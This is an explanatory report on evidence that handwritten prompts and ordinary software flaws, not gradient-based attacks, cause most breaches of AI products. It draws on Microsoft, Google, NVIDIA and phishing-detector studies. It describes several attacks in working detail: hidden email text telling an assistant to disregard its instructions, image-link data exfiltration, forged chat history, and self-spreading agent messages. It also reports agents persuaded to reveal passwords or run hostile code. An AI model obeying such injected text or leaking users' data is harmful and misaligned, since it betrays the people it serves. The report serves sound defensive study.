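# Why simple, low-cost attacks dominate real breaches of AI products

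## What is being claimed, and what counts as a simple attack?

AI products are software built around a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers (its weights) that developers tune on data. Examples include spam filters and chatbots built on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. These products have the usual weaknesses of software. They also have a weakness of their own, because a person can give the model an input that makes it err or follow the wrong instructions, without changing any code.

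Adversarial machine learning is the study of such inputs and of other attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. Researchers showed in 2004 that they could fool spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a more systematic method. They calculated how each small change to an input would alter the model's error, a quantity called a gradient, and changed the input accordingly. A large research field grew up around this method. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports more than 11,000 papers on attacks and defences between 2021 and July 2024.

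Professional attackers of AI products have come to doubt that gradients matter much in practice. Several large companies keep an AI red team, a group that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Observers claim, based on these teams' publications, that attackers mostly break AI products with handwritten prompts and ordinary software flaws, and seldom with inputs computed from a model's gradients.

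The claim that simple, low-cost attacks dominate real breaches of AI products combines separate publications from Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA, which differ in what they assert. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) states that "basic" techniques often work as well as gradient-based methods and sometimes better. Google's *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) expected most attacks on real AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats, which is a forecast rather than a count. An October 2025 post by NVIDIA's red team named the three most significant weaknesses it had found across dozens of applications, but made no comparison with gradient methods. The slogan that usually accompanies the claim comes from *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position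 paper by academics and industry practitioners.

Only Microsoft's version compares the methods directly, and it is hedged. Bullwinkel and colleagues call gradient-based attacks powerful, but often impractical or unnecessary.

### A product is more than its model

For example, a user might ask an AI email assistant to summarise the messages that arrived overnight, one of which came from a stranger. Ordinary code fetches the messages and combines them into one text with the user's question and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The model receives that text and returns a summary. Ordinary code then displays the summary with its links and images and, if the model's output calls for it, runs a tool such as "send a reply".

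The model is one part of this chain, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that in some systems an input may never reach it. Network intrusion detectors, for instance, often divert traffic that matches a known attack signature into a separate process that uses no machine learning. Language models have narrow uses on their own, so developers add document search, memory, tools and access controls. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk on what NVIDIA's testers had seen in deployed systems, Harang (2024) says that most of the trouble lies in those additions.

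Fabian and Crisp note that some attacks that succeed in a laboratory do not apply to deployed products, while an attack that looks harmless against a model in isolation can be catastrophic in a product with access to sensitive data. For example, a bare model that follows a stranger's instructions prints an odd sentence, but an email assistant that follows the same instructions may send mail in the user's name.

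### Three families of attack

The stranger's easiest option is to write to the model. A handcrafted prompt is text or an image that a person composes, without optimisation, to make a model break its rules. The stranger adds a paragraph to a dull email, in white text on a white background so the user won't see it, telling the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions and put a certain link at the top of the summary. Fabian and Crisp describe this trick against an AI phishing filter, and note that the sender doesn't need to know how the filter works and loses nothing if the attempt fails. The trick can work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and, as Harang explains, has no built-in separation between the developer's commands and the rest of the text.

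Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input that override the developer's or the user's. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, email or web page. It is direct when the person using the product types them, for example to make the assistant reveal its system prompt. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training or filters should block. For example, a user might get the assistant to draft a scam letter by asking it to play a character who writes them. Vassilev and colleagues list role-play among the manual jailbreak methods, along with encoding a request or translating it into a less common language.

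Specialists disagree about whether a jailbreak is a security failure at all. Harang's slides put jailbreaking under the heading "Still not a security issue". Bullwinkel and colleagues test for harmful content as well as for intrusions and data theft, and their first case study is a jailbreak. Any count of how AI products "mostly fail" depends on whether it includes jailbreaks.

Instead of attacking the model, the stranger could look for a conventional bug, a flaw that software without AI can also have, such as a weak password, excessive permissions or an outdated library. If the assistant uses an old media library to preview attachments, a malformed file might give the stranger a way into the company's internal network. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a flaw of this type in a video-processing product. Such flaws can also expose data without an attack. NVIDIA describes applications that copy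 company documents into a searchable store using broader permissions than the individual user has, so an innocent question can bring back files the user should never see. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, so a reader who knows only the adversarial machine learning literature will miss this family of flaws almost entirely.

Prompts and bugs often work together. Suppose the hidden paragraph tells the assistant to include an image in its summary and to write some of the user's private correspondence into the image's web address. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the correspondence to the stranger's server. The theft needs both the hidden instruction and display code that loads images from anywhere. Classifying it as only a prompt attack or only a software bug would be arbitrary, but neither part requires computing a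 gradient.

A gradient-based attack computes an input that makes a model err or follow the attacker's instructions. It uses the derivatives of the model's loss, a number that measures how far the output is from a target. The stranger would choose a target, such as a summary that opens with the malicious link, and start with a meaningless string of characters. A program would then revise the string over many rounds, using these derivatives to find promising changes. The stranger would put the finished string in the email, where it may look like gibberish to a human reader.

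To do this directly, the stranger needs full access to the model's weights and gradients, called white-box access. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs. The stranger starts with even less, because he can send a message but cannot see the summary it produces. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems "invisible" because an outsider may not learn whether anything happened, when, or why.

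The stranger could get round this obstacle by subscribing to the same product and experimenting on his own mailbox. Or he could attempt a transfer attack, computing the string on a model he holds and then using it against another. Vassilev and colleagues report that strings computed on models with public weights have also worked against closed ones. They also describe Neural Exec, a technique that computes triggers for indirect prompt injection that can still work after a document-search system splits and filters its sources. A gradient-based attack on the email assistant is therefore conceivable, but it requires more from the attacker than a simple attack does, as the table shows.

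| Family | What the stranger must know | What he must own | What he must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted prompt | That the target probably uses an AI assistant | An email account | Time to write and retry |
| Conventional bug | Which components the product runs, or one employee's password | Ordinary hacking tools, sometimes nothing | Very little for a known flaw, a great deal for a new one |
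| Gradient-based attack | The weights of the target model or of a similar one | A copy of that model and hardware to run it | Computing time and machine-learning skill, with no assurance that the result transfers |

Bullwinkel and colleagues give the same two reasons for avoiding gradients: computing them is expensive, and it requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not provide. They give no figure for the expense.

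### Simple means cheap

Here, an attack is "simple" if it takes little skill, time and money, regardless of how much damage it does. Vassilev and colleagues discuss an email that instructs an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so that a few written sentences spread like a computer worm. Fabian and Crisp make the same point about theft, noting that an adversary can steal a competitor's model by sending a phishing email to one of the competitor's engineers, working through the company network and copying the file.

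The families also do not line up perfectly with the skill and effort an attack takes. Harang shows a handcrafted prompt, written by his colleague Kai Greshake, with five nested parts. One evades a topic filter, another steers the product's preprocessing, and the others make the model write code, break that code out of its restricted environment and run a command on the target machine. The prompt required no gradient computation, but few people could have written it. By contrast, Fabian and Crisp imagine a user who wants a celebrity-photo site to mistake him for a star. The site's model is open source, so he can alter his photo with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient and is easy for someone who can follow a tutorial.

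His photo is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. The term covers alterations made by computation and by hand. A scammer also makes one by stretching a bank's logo until a phishing detector no longer recognises it.

Some attacks belong to none of the three families. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests a gradient-based attack on malware detection, but it also considers an adversary who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. Some tools have one language model write jailbreaks for another while a third judges the results. These methods are automated but need no gradients, so evidence that attackers avoid gradients does not show that they do everything by hand.

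### Findings, demonstrations and breaches

The evidence on all this comes in three kinds, and writers on AI security often run them together.

A finding is a weakness that an in-house team identifies. The team has permission, usually has some inside knowledge, and chooses what to try, which affects what it finds. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to prioritise simple techniques. A team that follows this advice will report mostly simple failures, regardless of what a patient specialist with a large computing budget might have found. A finding also does not show whether any criminal ever noticed the same weakness.

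Outside researchers produce demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible under conditions the researchers set. Those conditions may include knowledge or access that a real attacker would lack. Vassilev and colleagues list several demonstrations against commercial security products, including Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection, but say these did not result in attacks in the wild.

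A breach is an unauthorised intrusion or data loss that actually happened, so it shows that someone used a method and that it worked at least once. But the public record contains only the breaches that victims noticed and someone disclosed, and a victim might never notice an intruder who used a computed input to evade a detector. A method's absence from the record is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't use it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats an earlier observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. This observation would carry little weight alone, but the paper strengthens it somewhat by pointing out that outsiders have neither a deployed detector's gradients nor a practical way to query it.

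Real attacks can also fall short of a breach. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state workforce agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The count is good evidence of what fraudsters try, but it doesn't measure how often they succeeded.

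Which attacks work and which attacks real attackers use are separate questions. Findings and demonstrations bear most directly on the first, which is the one Microsoft's comparison of basic and gradient-based techniques addresses. The slogan about real attackers addresses the second, which only traces of real attacks can settle. The answers could easily differ, since an attack that works well may still go unused because an easier one also works.

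## What did the Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA red teams report?

Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018. The team first looked for conventional bugs and ways to fool older machine-learning models, so it had practice with the attacks in the research literature before chatbots became common products. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products built on generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video). Bullwinkel and colleagues summarized this work in eight lessons and five case studies.

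In some operations there is no attacker, and the team plays an ordinary user who runs into trouble by accident. Two of the five case studies are like this. One examines a chatbot's replies to a person in distress, and the other examines gender bias in an image generator. Two more are handwritten jailbreaks, and the fifth is a conventional bug. None of the five uses gradients. But the team chose them to illustrate its lessons, so they can't show how often the team found each kind of failure.

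### Handwritten prompts against computed ones

In Lesson 2, "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system", Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft conclude that "basic" techniques work better than gradient-based ones at least some of the time. They support this with examples from their own work and an academic study of phishing pages, but they give no success rates for either method and describe no trial that ran both against the same product. The comparison is therefore their judgement as experienced attackers.

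Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of Crescendo, a method in which the attacker opens with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one over several turns. They call it highly effective against a wide range of models. Another example comes from a test of a vision language model, which takes a picture and a text prompt and replies in text. When the team asked for help with illegal activities in the text prompt, the model usually refused. When they wrote the malicious instructions across a picture instead, it often complied. They blame insufficient safety training, which had evidently covered the text input better than the image input. Researchers who attack vision models often compute faint changes to the pixels, but anyone with basic image-editing software could have carried out this attack.

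In a third operation, the team stole private user data. They first used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to get the application to reveal the names of its internal Python functions. An indirect prompt injection then led the model to write a script that called those functions, and the script sent out the data when it ran. The testers wrote all the prompts by hand. A computed string could have replaced one of them, but the attacker would still have needed the function names and a place where the model's code would run. Bullwinkel and colleagues' main reason for thinking about whole systems is that the most effective attacks often combine several weaknesses.

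Google's red team likens attacking AI to social engineering, such as talking an employee into handing over a password (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026, *How Google Does It*). A conventional exploit usually works the same way every time, but a language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next attempt or after a small rewording. Harang makes the same point statistically, noting that even an improbable output will eventually appear if an attacker can keep trying. Repeated attempts can therefore partly replace an optimiser. Fabian and Rosenblatt add that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require a doctorate in computer science and mathematics.

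Google has not dropped computed attacks, however. In 2023 Fabian and Crisp named six techniques they considered most relevant and realistic for real adversaries: prompt attacks, training data extraction, backdoors, adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft. In one of their scenarios, a social network uses a model to block unsafe photos, and the attacker, who has no access to that model, uses a transfer attack. The attacker computes altered photos on a substitute model and tries several until one gets past the filter. Fabian and Crisp say such attacks transfer "reasonably well" between models. In their lesson on gradients, Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the lack of access as an obstacle and don't discuss transfer attacks.

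In March 2026, Google's team still listed adversarial examples among the attacks it simulates. But its scenarios are illustrations, and neither publication gives results for any of the six techniques. Google's list is evidence that a professional team takes computed attacks seriously enough to practise them, but without results, readers can't judge whether these attacks work better than a handwritten prompt.

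### Old flaws in new products

In Lesson 7, which covers the software around the model, Bullwinkel and colleagues list outdated components, poor error handling, passwords left in source code and weak encryption of network traffic. These problems all predate generative AI.

Their example is an application that uses generative AI to process video. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for reading and converting media files. The team scanned the services behind the application and then wrote a malicious playlist, a small file listing where a media program should fetch the pieces of a video. The playlist could make the old version of FFmpeg request addresses inside the company's network that an outsider could not reach directly. The team watched the application's responses for details of those internal resources. This flaw is called server-side request forgery, because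 the attacker gets a trusted server to make requests for him. It could have let him gain higher privileges in the system. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an environment with no access to network resources. The attack did not require fooling a generative model, and the same flaw could have appeared in any website that converts videos.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a demonstration by outside researchers who studied encrypted traffic from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The encryption hid the words but not the length of each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. An eavesdropper could use those lengths to reconstruct the replies and infer what users were discussing. Better model training would not have prevented the leak, because it came from how the products transmitted data.

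The lesson also covers new risks. Microsoft's testers used indirect prompt injection in various operations to change a model's behaviour and extract private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues urge red teams to look for both old and new weaknesses, but do not claim that either kind is more common.

Fabian and Crisp made Google's "run-of-the-mill" forecast while arguing that established security practice remains relevant to AI, and they immediately warned that language models bring new vulnerabilities. The forecast therefore supports only the part of the popular claim about ordinary cyber threats and has no bearing on whether handwritten prompts work better than computed ones. Elsewhere in the report, they warn that attacks on AI systems quickly become complex and that red teams benefit from AI specialists, which fits poorly with the claim's emphasis on simplicity.

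Nearly three years later, the team still had few recorded attacks to check its forecast against. Fabian and Rosenblatt cite the "fortunate rarity (so far)" of real-world AI attacks as a reason for red teaming, because other security defences draw on a wealth of past breaches and AI defences cannot yet do so. They write that a targeted attack on the AI might sometimes be the path of least resistance and that sometimes a traditional exploit is, but they don't say which attackers will prefer.

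*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026), from Mandiant, a separate security group at Google Cloud, describes a test that combined a conventional software attack with manipulation of the model. The target was a bank's pre-production chatbot. Mandiant's testers found an exposed interface to the application and used it for SQL injection, a decades-old technique that slips database commands into an input field. This gave them remote control of the database server. They also found that the user's browser sent the whole chat history back to the server in a form that anyone could edit, so they added fake messages that appeared to come from the system itself. The model treated the forged history as genuine, ignored its main instructions and let the testers make unauthorised changes to accounts. Mandiant sells assessments of this kind and had reason to choose a striking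 example, but the mechanism is easy to follow, and the attack needed no computation on the model.

### Three places where a prompt meets a bug

NVIDIA's red team gives the clearest account of how the two kinds of weakness combine. Harang's 2024 talk at the security conference Black Hat supplies much of the detail behind the three leading findings that NVIDIA published in October 2025.

**Running code that the model wrote.** Suppose an analyst asks an assistant for average sales by region, and a language model writes a few lines of Python to calculate them. To get the answer, the application passes the code to a function such as "exec" or "eval", which runs whatever text it receives. An attacker who can influence the prompt can get the model to write different code, and the application will run that too. NVIDIA calls this remote code execution, meaning that an outsider can run commands on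 someone else's machine.

The application in Harang's example filtered out off-topic questions and allowed only a limited version of Python, for use on a table of data it had already loaded. But it also sent its intermediate results back to the user, including the filter's decisions, so an attacker could see which defenses he had to get past. The limited Python also let code indirectly reach the module that controls the operating system. Harang's colleague Kai Greshake exploited both mistakes with a five-part prompt. Old versions of LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, had a similar flaw. The model turned a request into a database query or a web address, and the library ran the query or fetched the address. Fetching the address produced the same kind of forged request as the FFmpeg bug, with a prompt in place of a malicious video file.

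**Wrong permissions on retrieval data.** Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application searches a store of documents, pastes the best matches into the prompt and asks the model to answer from them. NVIDIA found problems with who can read the store and who can write to it.

Copying documents through an account with overly broad access is only one cause of the reading problem. Staff may have set the wrong permissions on the original files, which the store then copies. Or someone may withdraw a colleague's access to a file, and the store may take time to reflect the change. Harang observes that people are terrible at maintaining permissions and that these systems are very good at search, so a salary spreadsheet that sat unnoticed in a badly protected folder for years can suddenly turn up in a search.

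Writing to the store is often even easier. If an assistant searches a user's email, anyone who knows the address can add a document. Harang describes an attacker who silently shares an online document with the victim. When the victim later asks about its subject, the search retrieves the document and the attacker's text shapes the answer. The attacker can target one person and one topic, which makes the attack very hard to detect. In the TechTarget interview *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), Harang contrasted this attack, in which a third party influences what someone else sees, with jailbreaking, in which the person who writes the prompt also receives the result.

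**Links and images in the answer.** Assistants often format their replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. An injected prompt can make the assistant put private text in an image's web address, and the user's browser then sends out that text when it loads the image. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published this method in mid-2023, and NVIDIA was still finding applications vulnerable to it more than two years later.

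Harang's team used a variant with an ordinary link. The injected prompt first bypassed a filter that removed links, then created a link whose text gave no hint of its address. The address contained information from the user's session. Unlike the image version, which needs no user action, this one works only if the user clicks the link.

Running model-written code and displaying untrusted links both become dangerous when an injected prompt exploits carelessly written software, so neither is purely a prompt attack or purely a bug. The bad read permissions are clearly a bug.

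Harang's talk provides little evidence about gradient-based attacks because he set the subject aside, calling attacks on the model alone important but "well-covered elsewhere". He limited the talk to security problems that his team had observed in deployed systems, and warned that retrieval applications were over-represented because the team met them so often. One attack in his slides does involve a search for effective tokens. In *Phantom*, a 2024 paper by outside researchers, the attacker finds a collection of tokens that closely matches a chosen topic, appends malicious instructions in plain English and adds the result to a retrieval store. The tokens make the system retrieve the document, and the instructions steer the answer. Harang used *Phantom* to explain a weakness in retrieval, and did not present the attack as something his team had found in a product.

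### The same teams on agents

All three teams have since started testing agents, AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Most of the attacks they report still consist of words.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) summarises twelve months of tests on deployed agents. The testers most consistently exploited the human approval step, in which an agent must ask a person before it does something risky. They wore people down with repeated requests, split harmful actions into steps that each looked acceptable, and manipulated agents that decided for themselves when to ask. Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way to gain initial access. In several cases, an attack that began in an outside document led to a serious result, such as data theft, without anyone doing more than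 starting the agent.

Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the system, such as the names of its tools, and the testers could often get these details just by asking. Microsoft describes this as turning black-box probing into a "white-box exploit path". The phrase could mislead readers of the research literature, because the tester has learned how the application works but still lacks the model's weights and so cannot compute a gradient.

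Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, could message one another. The researchers sent one agent a single message, disguised as a relay game, with instructions to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, and pass the instructions on to another agent of its choice. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and all of them disclosed private data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 language model calls at the owners' expense. It stopped only when the agents reached their activity limits.

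NVIDIA's testers also relied on persuasion. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the company's July 2026 account of six months of assessments, reports that the most common failure was missing access control. Several agents held an employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. The testers often claimed to be administrators or to be debugging, and the agents regularly obeyed. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine. The testers also led an agent through a plausible task that kept producing errors, then pretended to discover that its stored passwords were the cause and persuaded it to reveal them. They asked other agents to install a software package that ran hostile code during installation, a request that looks routine for a coding assistant.

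NVIDIA has demonstrated similar attacks on other companies' products. Witts (2025), in *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits*, reports an attack on Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. The team hid instructions in source-code comments, which made the editor run commands on the programmer's computer.

NVIDIA's red team also studies computed attacks. *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, from January 2026, adapts older attacks on image classifiers to models that read both pictures and text. According to daily.dev's summary, it uses projected gradient descent, which changes an image in many small steps guided by the gradient. So a lack of skill doesn't explain why NVIDIA's leading findings include no gradient-based attacks. However, the post is research on a technique and doesn't show that the team has broken a product this way.

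### How far the reports agree

The three publications behind the popular claim overlap less than the claim suggests.

| Publication | Products behind it | Main claim | Comparison with gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft, January 2025 | More than 100 | Basic techniques often work as well or better, and old security flaws still matter | Direct, but without success rates |
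| Fabian and Crisp, Google, July 2023 | No number given | Most attacks on AI systems will be ordinary cyber threats | None, though adversarial examples are on the list of realistic techniques |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Dozens | Three weaknesses in application design matter most | None |

The three red teams agree that the product around the model deserves as much attention as the model. Fabian and Rosenblatt make the strongest claim, that the "vast majority" of AI security issues appear only after a company builds the model into a product and lets the model act.

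None of the three red teams publishes counts by technique. Bullwinkel and colleagues chart the types of product they tested and the share of each year's operations devoted to safety or security problems, but not the methods that succeeded. NVIDIA ranks its findings without giving numbers. Microsoft's 2026 update uses phrases such as "very high frequency", which could mean half of all engagements or nearly all of them. None of these publications supports a figure for the percentage of AI products that fail to simple prompts.

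NVIDIA has come closer to measurement in a different project. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* reports that a team from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI released more than ten thousand records of attack and defence runs, alongside a case study of NVIDIA's research assistant. Such records can show how one product responds to attacks the testers selected, but they can't establish which weaknesses are most common across the industry.

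### Does a red team stop too soon?

Even if every finding above is correct, the conclusion is open to doubt, because a red team that gets into a system with a plain request has little reason to spend a week computing a string that might do the same.

The teams' own descriptions give this objection considerable support. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple techniques first. They also advise testers to start with a harmful outcome, work backwards to how an adversary might cause it, and leave out tests that are unlikely to produce results. This is a sensible way to find dangerous flaws quickly, but a poor way to compare methods. Once Mandiant's testers controlled the bank's database server, they would have learned little more about the bank's exposure from gradient-based attacks on the chatbot.

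When Microsoft's vision language model refused written requests, the testers tried several techniques and found that text on a picture worked. When strict limits on outgoing network connections blocked NVIDIA's testers, they worked through the chat window instead. This was slower and less reliable, but they could often extract passwords that way. Both methods took few resources. NVIDIA adds that the newest models are harder to manipulate, although someone with enough time and expertise can still manipulate nearly all of them.

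A better test would repeatedly block the simple attacks and record what still worked. Microsoft came close to this when it put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attack and repair. If computed attacks matter more once the easy ones are blocked, they should have appeared in the later rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not break the results down by round or technique, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

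Figures from outside the three companies suggest that manually written attacks have limits. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 participants in 30 language-model challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. This is evidence that automation helps, but not much evidence that gradients do, because an automated attack can simply generate and try many prompts. The participants who automated their attacks may also have been more skilled, and a challenge is a puzzle with a known goal, unlike a product with customers and a security team.

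Because the red teams stopped early, their reports can't show that computed attacks would have failed, or even that they would have done worse than simple ones. Stopping early is less of a problem when the reports are used to predict what a real attacker would try, since an attacker who gets in with a simple method also has no reason to try a harder one.

Red teams and criminals face different choices in some respects, although that defence assumes they are similar. Google's testers may attack only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the testers may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone, and they use synthetic accounts in place of real customer data. A criminal can pay an employee for a password, so the exercises may leave out some of the simplest attacks. Red teams can also find weaknesses that criminals never get a chance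 to use. The NVIDIA team behind the three leading findings assesses applications before they reach production, when developers can still fix them.

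## How do real phishers get past machine-learning detectors?

Red-team reports describe what authorised testers try, so claims about real attackers need evidence of what criminals do. Phishing pages provide some, because phishers have to put them on the open web. A phishing page is a fake website, often a copy of a well-known company's login page, that collects the passwords or card numbers people type into it. Security companies keep blocklists of known phishing pages, but a blocklist can't stop a page that nobody has reported yet, so many companies also use machine learning to recognise new ones. Researchers can collect the pages that a detector had difficulty classifying and look for signs of how the phishers tried to evade it.

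Apruzzese and colleagues did this in the paper that the popular claim's slogan comes from. The paper also analyses a phishing-evasion competition and reviews the research literature, but its phishing case study is the main evidence on how criminals work.

The idea came from a week-long seminar on machine-learning security at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, which most of the authors attended in July 2022. The opening talk presented a survey of practitioners' views on defending their models against attack. The general response was "Why do so?" In a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues recalled that several industry attendees kept saying "Real attackers guess". About a week after the seminar, two of the authors began to ask whether real attackers compute gradients.

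They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In the talk, they said they had found no incident involving gradients. Because a keyword search finds only reports that use those words, they then asked a security company for records from a phishing detector it was running for customers.

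### A hundred pages from one month

The company's detector combined several image classifiers, including one that identified the company logo on a page and another that compared the page's overall appearance with that of known sites. Together, the classifiers produced a score for how likely the page was to be phishing. The detector blocked or allowed the page automatically if the score was clear, and otherwise passed it to human analysts, whose decisions helped improve the system.

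In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues limited their search to imitations of the 40 websites that phishers copied most often that month, which left 9,174 pages with uncertain scores. Two of the researchers independently checked the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and met regularly to settle disagreements. They stopped when they had 100 candidates, after looking at about 4,600 pages.

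They discarded the other 4,500 or so pages, which showed no sign of evasion but looked different from anything in the detector's training data. For example, a company might have adopted a new logo or, like Netflix, might often change the background of its login page. Only about 2 per cent of the inspected pages looked like possible evasion, so most of the detector's uncertainty was not caused by attackers trying to evade it.

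The authors then examined the 100 candidates closely and counted the tactics.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Altered login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
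| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Anyone with an image editor and basic knowledge of web pages could produce all of these effects, and phishers have used some of them against text-reading software for decades.

### Why a blurred logo can defeat a detector

Someone who sees a smudged PayPal logo will usually still recognise it, but software can fail in two ways.

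The first failure occurs when the detector reads the text in a logo. Many logos contain the company's name, which a detector can extract with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into text. OCR depends on the shapes of the letters, so blurring, stretching, cropping or masking the logo may cause it to return the wrong name or none.

The second failure occurs when the detector compares logos. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, studied several such detectors, including an academic one called Phishpedia. Phishpedia finds the logo in a screenshot, converts it into a list of numbers that summarises its appearance, and compares that list with the lists for known companies' logos. If the best match scores at least 0.83, Phishpedia checks whether the web address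 belongs to that company. A PayPal logo at an address that doesn't belong to PayPal, for example, indicates phishing. If the best match scores lower, Phishpedia has no brand to check the address against, so it lets the page through.

A phisher therefore only needs to push the similarity score below the cut-off. In one real case, Phishpedia gave a Facebook logo a score of 0.78 and missed the page. PhishIntention, a related detector that also uses OCR features, scored the same logo at 0.92 and recognised it.

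Ji and colleagues also tested how different changes to a logo affect detection. They took screenshots of genuine pages from 110 companies, altered the logos, and paired the altered screenshots with lookalike web addresses that a phisher might register. Some changes were visible, such as blurring the logo or replacing its font. Others were faint changes computed with standard attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The table shows how often two of the detectors caught the fake page.

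| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Colour replaced | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Font replaced | 34.7% | 13.2% |
| Resized | 60.6% | 21.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 59.8% | 21.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 58.3% | 20.0% |

Blurring cut both detectors' catch rates by more than half, while the computed changes lowered Phishpedia's by less than ten percentage points. This is some of the most direct evidence that a crude change can work better than a computed one, because both kinds were tested on the same detectors.

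However, the test favoured the crude changes because the researchers computed the attacked logos on one model and then used them against the others. The results therefore mainly describe a transfer attack, and an attacker with a copy of the target detector could probably do better. The detectors were also open academic models, and commercial products may respond differently. For example, resizing did little in this test, yet 11 of the 100 pages from the security company had stretched logos.

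### What a blocked spammer can learn

A phisher who tests his pages against a detector needs to know whether each change helped. This was difficult with the security company's product, because he would have had to subscribe to it, open his own page and wait to see whether the page appeared on a blocklist.

Large platforms make this kind of testing even harder. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, give the example of a spammer who tries to post a pornographic image on Facebook with text that lures people to a link. Facebook uses four layers of defence to stop such spam, whereas a research paper would typically involve one model that scans the image and blocks or allows it.

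1. **Automation.** Facebook checks whether a script or bot is performing the action. This check covers people who only read pages as well as people who post, whether or not they have logged in.
2. **Access.** Posting requires an account, and most malicious activity comes from fake or hijacked ones. This layer checks whether the user obtained the account and its permissions legitimately.
3. **Activity.** Spammers have to behave differently from ordinary users to reach many people. Facebook looks at how quickly an account acts, what mix of actions it takes and how it interacts with other accounts.
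4. **Application.** The last layer examines the content itself for nudity, hate speech and other prohibited material. It contains the kind of deep learning model that researchers usually attack, but few events get this far.

If the spammer's post disappears, he might blame the image and alter its pixels, when Facebook had actually blocked the post because his account looked fake. Facebook would block the new post too, and he wouldn't learn whether the alteration worked.

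A spammer learns little from Facebook's response. After the layers produce their results, a separate component decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) or wait. The layers also influence one another. If an account looks suspicious, but not enough to block, Facebook may limit how often it can act. The spammer could send the same post twice and get different responses for reasons outside his control.

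These defences seriously hinder an attacker who has no copy of the model and wants to estimate its gradients from its responses. He needs to make many quick attempts and compare the answers, but the automation layer blocks quick attempts and the varying responses make the answers hard to compare. But the same defences also slow down a spammer who tries one handmade variation after another. Facebook's design explains why computing an attack on its image model would often be wasted effort, but it doesn't show what spammers actually do.

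### What the phishing sample could have missed

Apruzzese and colleagues write that the phishers' strategies have little in common with gradient-based attacks, but that they "cannot make such claims with certainty". In their 2023 talk, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". A finished page doesn't show whether a phisher blurred a logo by eye or used a program that tried many levels of blur and kept the one that worked best, so researchers would have to ask the phisher to be sure.

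It is also unclear whether the phishers were trying to evade detection. A blurry logo might come from carelessly copying a small image, and a missing logo from a broken link, so the table of tactics may include some simple mistakes.

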